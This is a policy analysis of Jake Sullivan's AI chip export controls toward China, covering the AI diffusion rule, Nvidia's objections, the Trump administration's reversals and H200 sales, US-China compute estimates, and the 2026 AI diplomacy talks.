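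His answer was "managed competition", which meant competing hard while talking enough to prevent a conflict and to cooperate where interests overlapped. He met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, every few months for two days at a time. In the White House transcript of the Bremmer talk, he says the Chinese side at first denounced the chip controls, but by 2024 each side was asking the other where it drew the line between economics and national security. They still disagreed at the end, but each had a better idea of what the other would do.

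Sullivan also told The Wire China in 2026 that restricting only a "small yard" of technologies showed Beijing that Washington could go further and was choosing not to. He called China's retaliatory limits on minerals such as gallium and germanium manageable. When Trump imposed tariffs of 145% in 2025, China threatened to withhold rare earths, and the Americans backed down. But Sullivan is comparing his own record with a rival's, and the tariffs were a far larger blow than the chip controls, so China's milder response to the controls does not prove that signaling restraint worked.

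Sullivan's best evidence that competition and cooperation can coexist is Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They issued it in Peru in November 2024, while both governments were adding to their export restrictions. The statement is also the best evidence that cooperation is slow. Sullivan first said it took "months, maybe years" to negotiate, then said in 2026 that it took a year, and he called it "the lowest of low hanging fruit". Neither country had an obvious reason to want a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. A framework that restricted what either side could build would surely take longer, and Axios paraphrased Sullivan as warning that AI was advancing in months, not years.

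Some Americans rejected managed competition because they thought its goal was too modest. Sullivan named Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who had argued that the United States should try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party rather than coexist with it. Sullivan expected a "steady state" of competition with no final victory. Bremmer suggested that China cooperated only because it believed the United States was not trying to overthrow its government, and Sullivan agreed that doing so would bring a dramatic reaction.

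### How the AI diffusion rule worked

By the end of 2024 Nvidia could not sell its best chips to buyers in China. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in South-East Asia, or buy them through a middleman there. The AI diffusion rule was meant to close those routes and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, while letting the rest of the world buy enough hardware to use AI. Sullivan said his team had taken most of a year to strike that balance.

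The rule divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked.
- China, Russia, Iran and some twenty other places under American arms embargoes remained subject to the existing bans.
- All other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced caps.

Bloomberg Law reported that the caps applied to both countries and companies. The White House fact sheet on the rule put the basic allowance at about 50,000 of the most advanced chips per country, which a government could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, so most universities and hospitals could ignore it.

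A company could escape the country cap by meeting security standards. If its headquarters were in an allied country, it could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed group, as long as it put no more than 7% of its worldwide AI computing in any one capped country. This favoured the big American cloud companies. A company from a capped country that met the standards got a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

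The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which only the very largest training runs would reach. The rule exempted models whose developers publish the weights.

### What he handed over

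The rule came out one week before Trump's inauguration. Sullivan told reporters he had informed the incoming team about it but that it was "not coordinated" with them. He pointed to a 120-day comment period, which meant the new administration did not have to act at once. The delay also made the rule easy to rescind, because most of its requirements would not take effect until 15 May and few companies would have spent much on complying by then. It was not the only late measure, as the Commerce Department published three rules restricting technology for China within about a week, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Biden's Nat'l Security Adviser to Trump*.

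Sullivan recommended more than export controls. At the U.S. Institute of Peace, he said Congress had never fully funded the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law better known for subsidising chip factories. He also encouraged Mike Waltz to keep a regular channel to Wang Yi, adding that it was perhaps not his place to give advice (USIP transcript).

Sullivan was more worried about electricity. He had told Bremmer that the one thing that made him nervous was whether the country could build clean power fast enough for AI, and that his team was looking for something it could still do about it. On 14 January Biden signed an order that opened federal land to very large AI data centres and required the companies to supply clean power to match. Trump revoked it in July 2025 and replaced it with an order that still offered federal land and faster permits but favoured gas, coal and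 nuclear power.

When Stephen Hadley asked Waltz for his own list of challenges, Waltz named the southern border, fentanyl, Chinese influence in Latin America and American dependence on foreign minerals and medicines, but not AI. Hadley had asked what worried him most over the next six months, which invited immediate problems, and Sullivan had covered AI a minute earlier. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Waltz thought AI unimportant, though it does suggest that Sullivan had not persuaded him to put it near the top.

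### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia publicly attacked the diffusion rule on the day of its release. Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called it misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and would weaken American competitiveness without making the United States safer. A country that could not buy enough American chips would have a reason to look for Chinese ones, and software developers tend to stay with the hardware they learn on.

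Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar case about China itself. He argues that restrictions could help Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, build a protected market, as EconoTimes reported in *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* in December 2026.

Sullivan answered Nvidia in a January 2026 interview with The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. He said Nvidia had warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money, but its market value had since risen from under $400 billion to several trillion. On the separate argument about Huawei, he said Chinese leaders had decided years before the controls to end their dependence on American chips, and would eventually push Nvidia out regardless of US policy. He cited Tesla, which had helped build the Chinese electric car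 industry that now competes with it.

Both sides could be partly right. China may have intended to replace American chips all along, and the controls may have given Chinese buyers a stronger reason to put up with Huawei's in the meantime. Nvidia's objection is strongest against the diffusion rule, which capped sales to friendly countries that had no plan to replace American chips.

### The forecast and the reversals

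Sullivan told Bloomberg on 13 January 2025 that Trump would probably keep the new limits, because both parties were worried about China. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day in office. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

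So the forecast failed within four months. The controls on China itself, which Sullivan also expected to last, at first tightened. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits. It let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told The New York Times, in a remark quoted by Brookings.

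Sullivan admitted to The Verge that he had not foreseen the reversal of the chip controls. In 2022 he had run an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI race with China might go, and every scenario assumed that the export controls would stay. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said. Two months later he told The Wire China that Trump's policy had seemed "deeply unpredictable" as he left office, referring to Trump's approach to China as a whole, which he thought might turn into either a grand bargain or a trade war. In the same answer he said that he had expected the chip controls to continue and that their reversal surprised him.

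Still, Sullivan had most of what he needed for a better forecast. If a grand bargain was possible, advanced chips were an obvious thing for Trump to offer.

The H200 decision had less effect in its first year than Sullivan feared. The Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. In July a senior department official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August, because China was now issuing import licences case by case as well. Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

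Chinese officials were slow to accept the sales, which counts against Sullivan's description of them as "a gift to China" but fits his claim that the officials meant to do without American chips. He had also warned that Chinese companies would use the chips to build data centres abroad and serve Chinese models to the rest of the world, and an allowance that mostly stays outside the mainland is well suited to that.

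Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, interim chief executive until Huang returned, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. American permission apparently remains in place, since Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, treats cancelling the H200 licences as something Washington might still do.

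The Trump administration has returned to the problem that the diffusion rule addressed. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres. It also required licences for five countries with a high risk of smuggling. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It is much narrower than Sullivan's rule and leaves most friendly countries alone, which addresses part of Nvidia's complaint. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said in late November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

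### Whether the controls preserved a lead

The United States has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. For the two countries as a whole, Rhodium Group estimated that the United States would have about six or seven times as much computing power as China in 2027 if enforcement of chip controls does not improve, and twelve times as much if enforcement is strict and H200 sales end.

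Under strict controls, the estimated American advantage in 2030 could be between five to one and seventeen to one, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the advantage would fall to between three to one and five to one. A successful Chinese chip industry could therefore cancel most of the effect of American policy.

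Smuggling and remote access to chips have already weakened the controls. In October 2026, Sullivan told a Harvard audience that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that these two routes bring its effective share closer to 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If he is right, most of the computing power available to Chinese developers comes from chips the controls were supposed to deny them.

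The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in hardware, and Sullivan put it at around six months. On 20 January 2025, the day he left office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came near the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Sullivan replied that the Chinese government had promoted that conclusion, and that DeepSeek's chief executive called the shortage of chips his main constraint. DeepSeek had also trained the underlying model on H800 chips, which the first version of the controls allowed. Its success is therefore better evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn than that limits don't work.

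Sullivan also argued that China would not want the restrictions lifted unless they worked. This argument is weaker, because governments also object to restrictions that are merely insulting or expensive.

Chip controls cannot stop every way of catching up. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, because it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls. But distillation needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

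The controls also do little to limit who uses Chinese AI. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Anyone can download these models and run them on American chips. This is awkward for Sullivan, who had agreed with Marc Andreessen that the world's AI applications should run on American technology.

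Sullivan wrote an essay for Foreign Affairs with Tal Feldman, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, and discussed it on PBS. The essay set out eight scenarios for the competition, based on three questions: whether AI keeps advancing rapidly towards superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is really trying to reach the frontier first. A six-month lead could be decisive if AI systems start building better successors and rivals cannot copy them, but it would matter little if progress is gradual and copying is easy. Brookings argued for looser controls partly on the ground that AI progress had levelled off, but AI has improved rapidly in 2026, so that reason no longer holds.

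### The talks in 2026

Sullivan told the Harvard audience that "the most important race of them all" might be avoiding a race to the bottom, in which neither country takes safety measures for fear of losing. He did not think China was ready to agree on slowing the most advanced AI. But he expected some form of diplomacy before the period was over, and it had already begun. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

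Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would go well beyond the sentence about nuclear weapons that Biden's team spent a year negotiating.

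The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres only days before Trump left for Shenzhen, and the meeting still went ahead. This supports Sullivan's claim that the two countries can compete and talk at the same time, but it does not yet support his hope that talking will produce limits.

Any serious limit would need a way to check compliance, and Sullivan pointed out in February 2026 that AI capability is harder to count than missiles. Cold War negotiators could agree on a number of launchers and use satellites to look for them. Satellites can also find a data centre, but they cannot show which model is running there or how capable it is, and a copy of the model's weights fits on a few disks. Chips are easier to count, but Sullivan's figures for China range from 4% of Nvidia's output to the equivalent of 40%, depending on whether they cover the chips China makes or the chips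 its companies can use.
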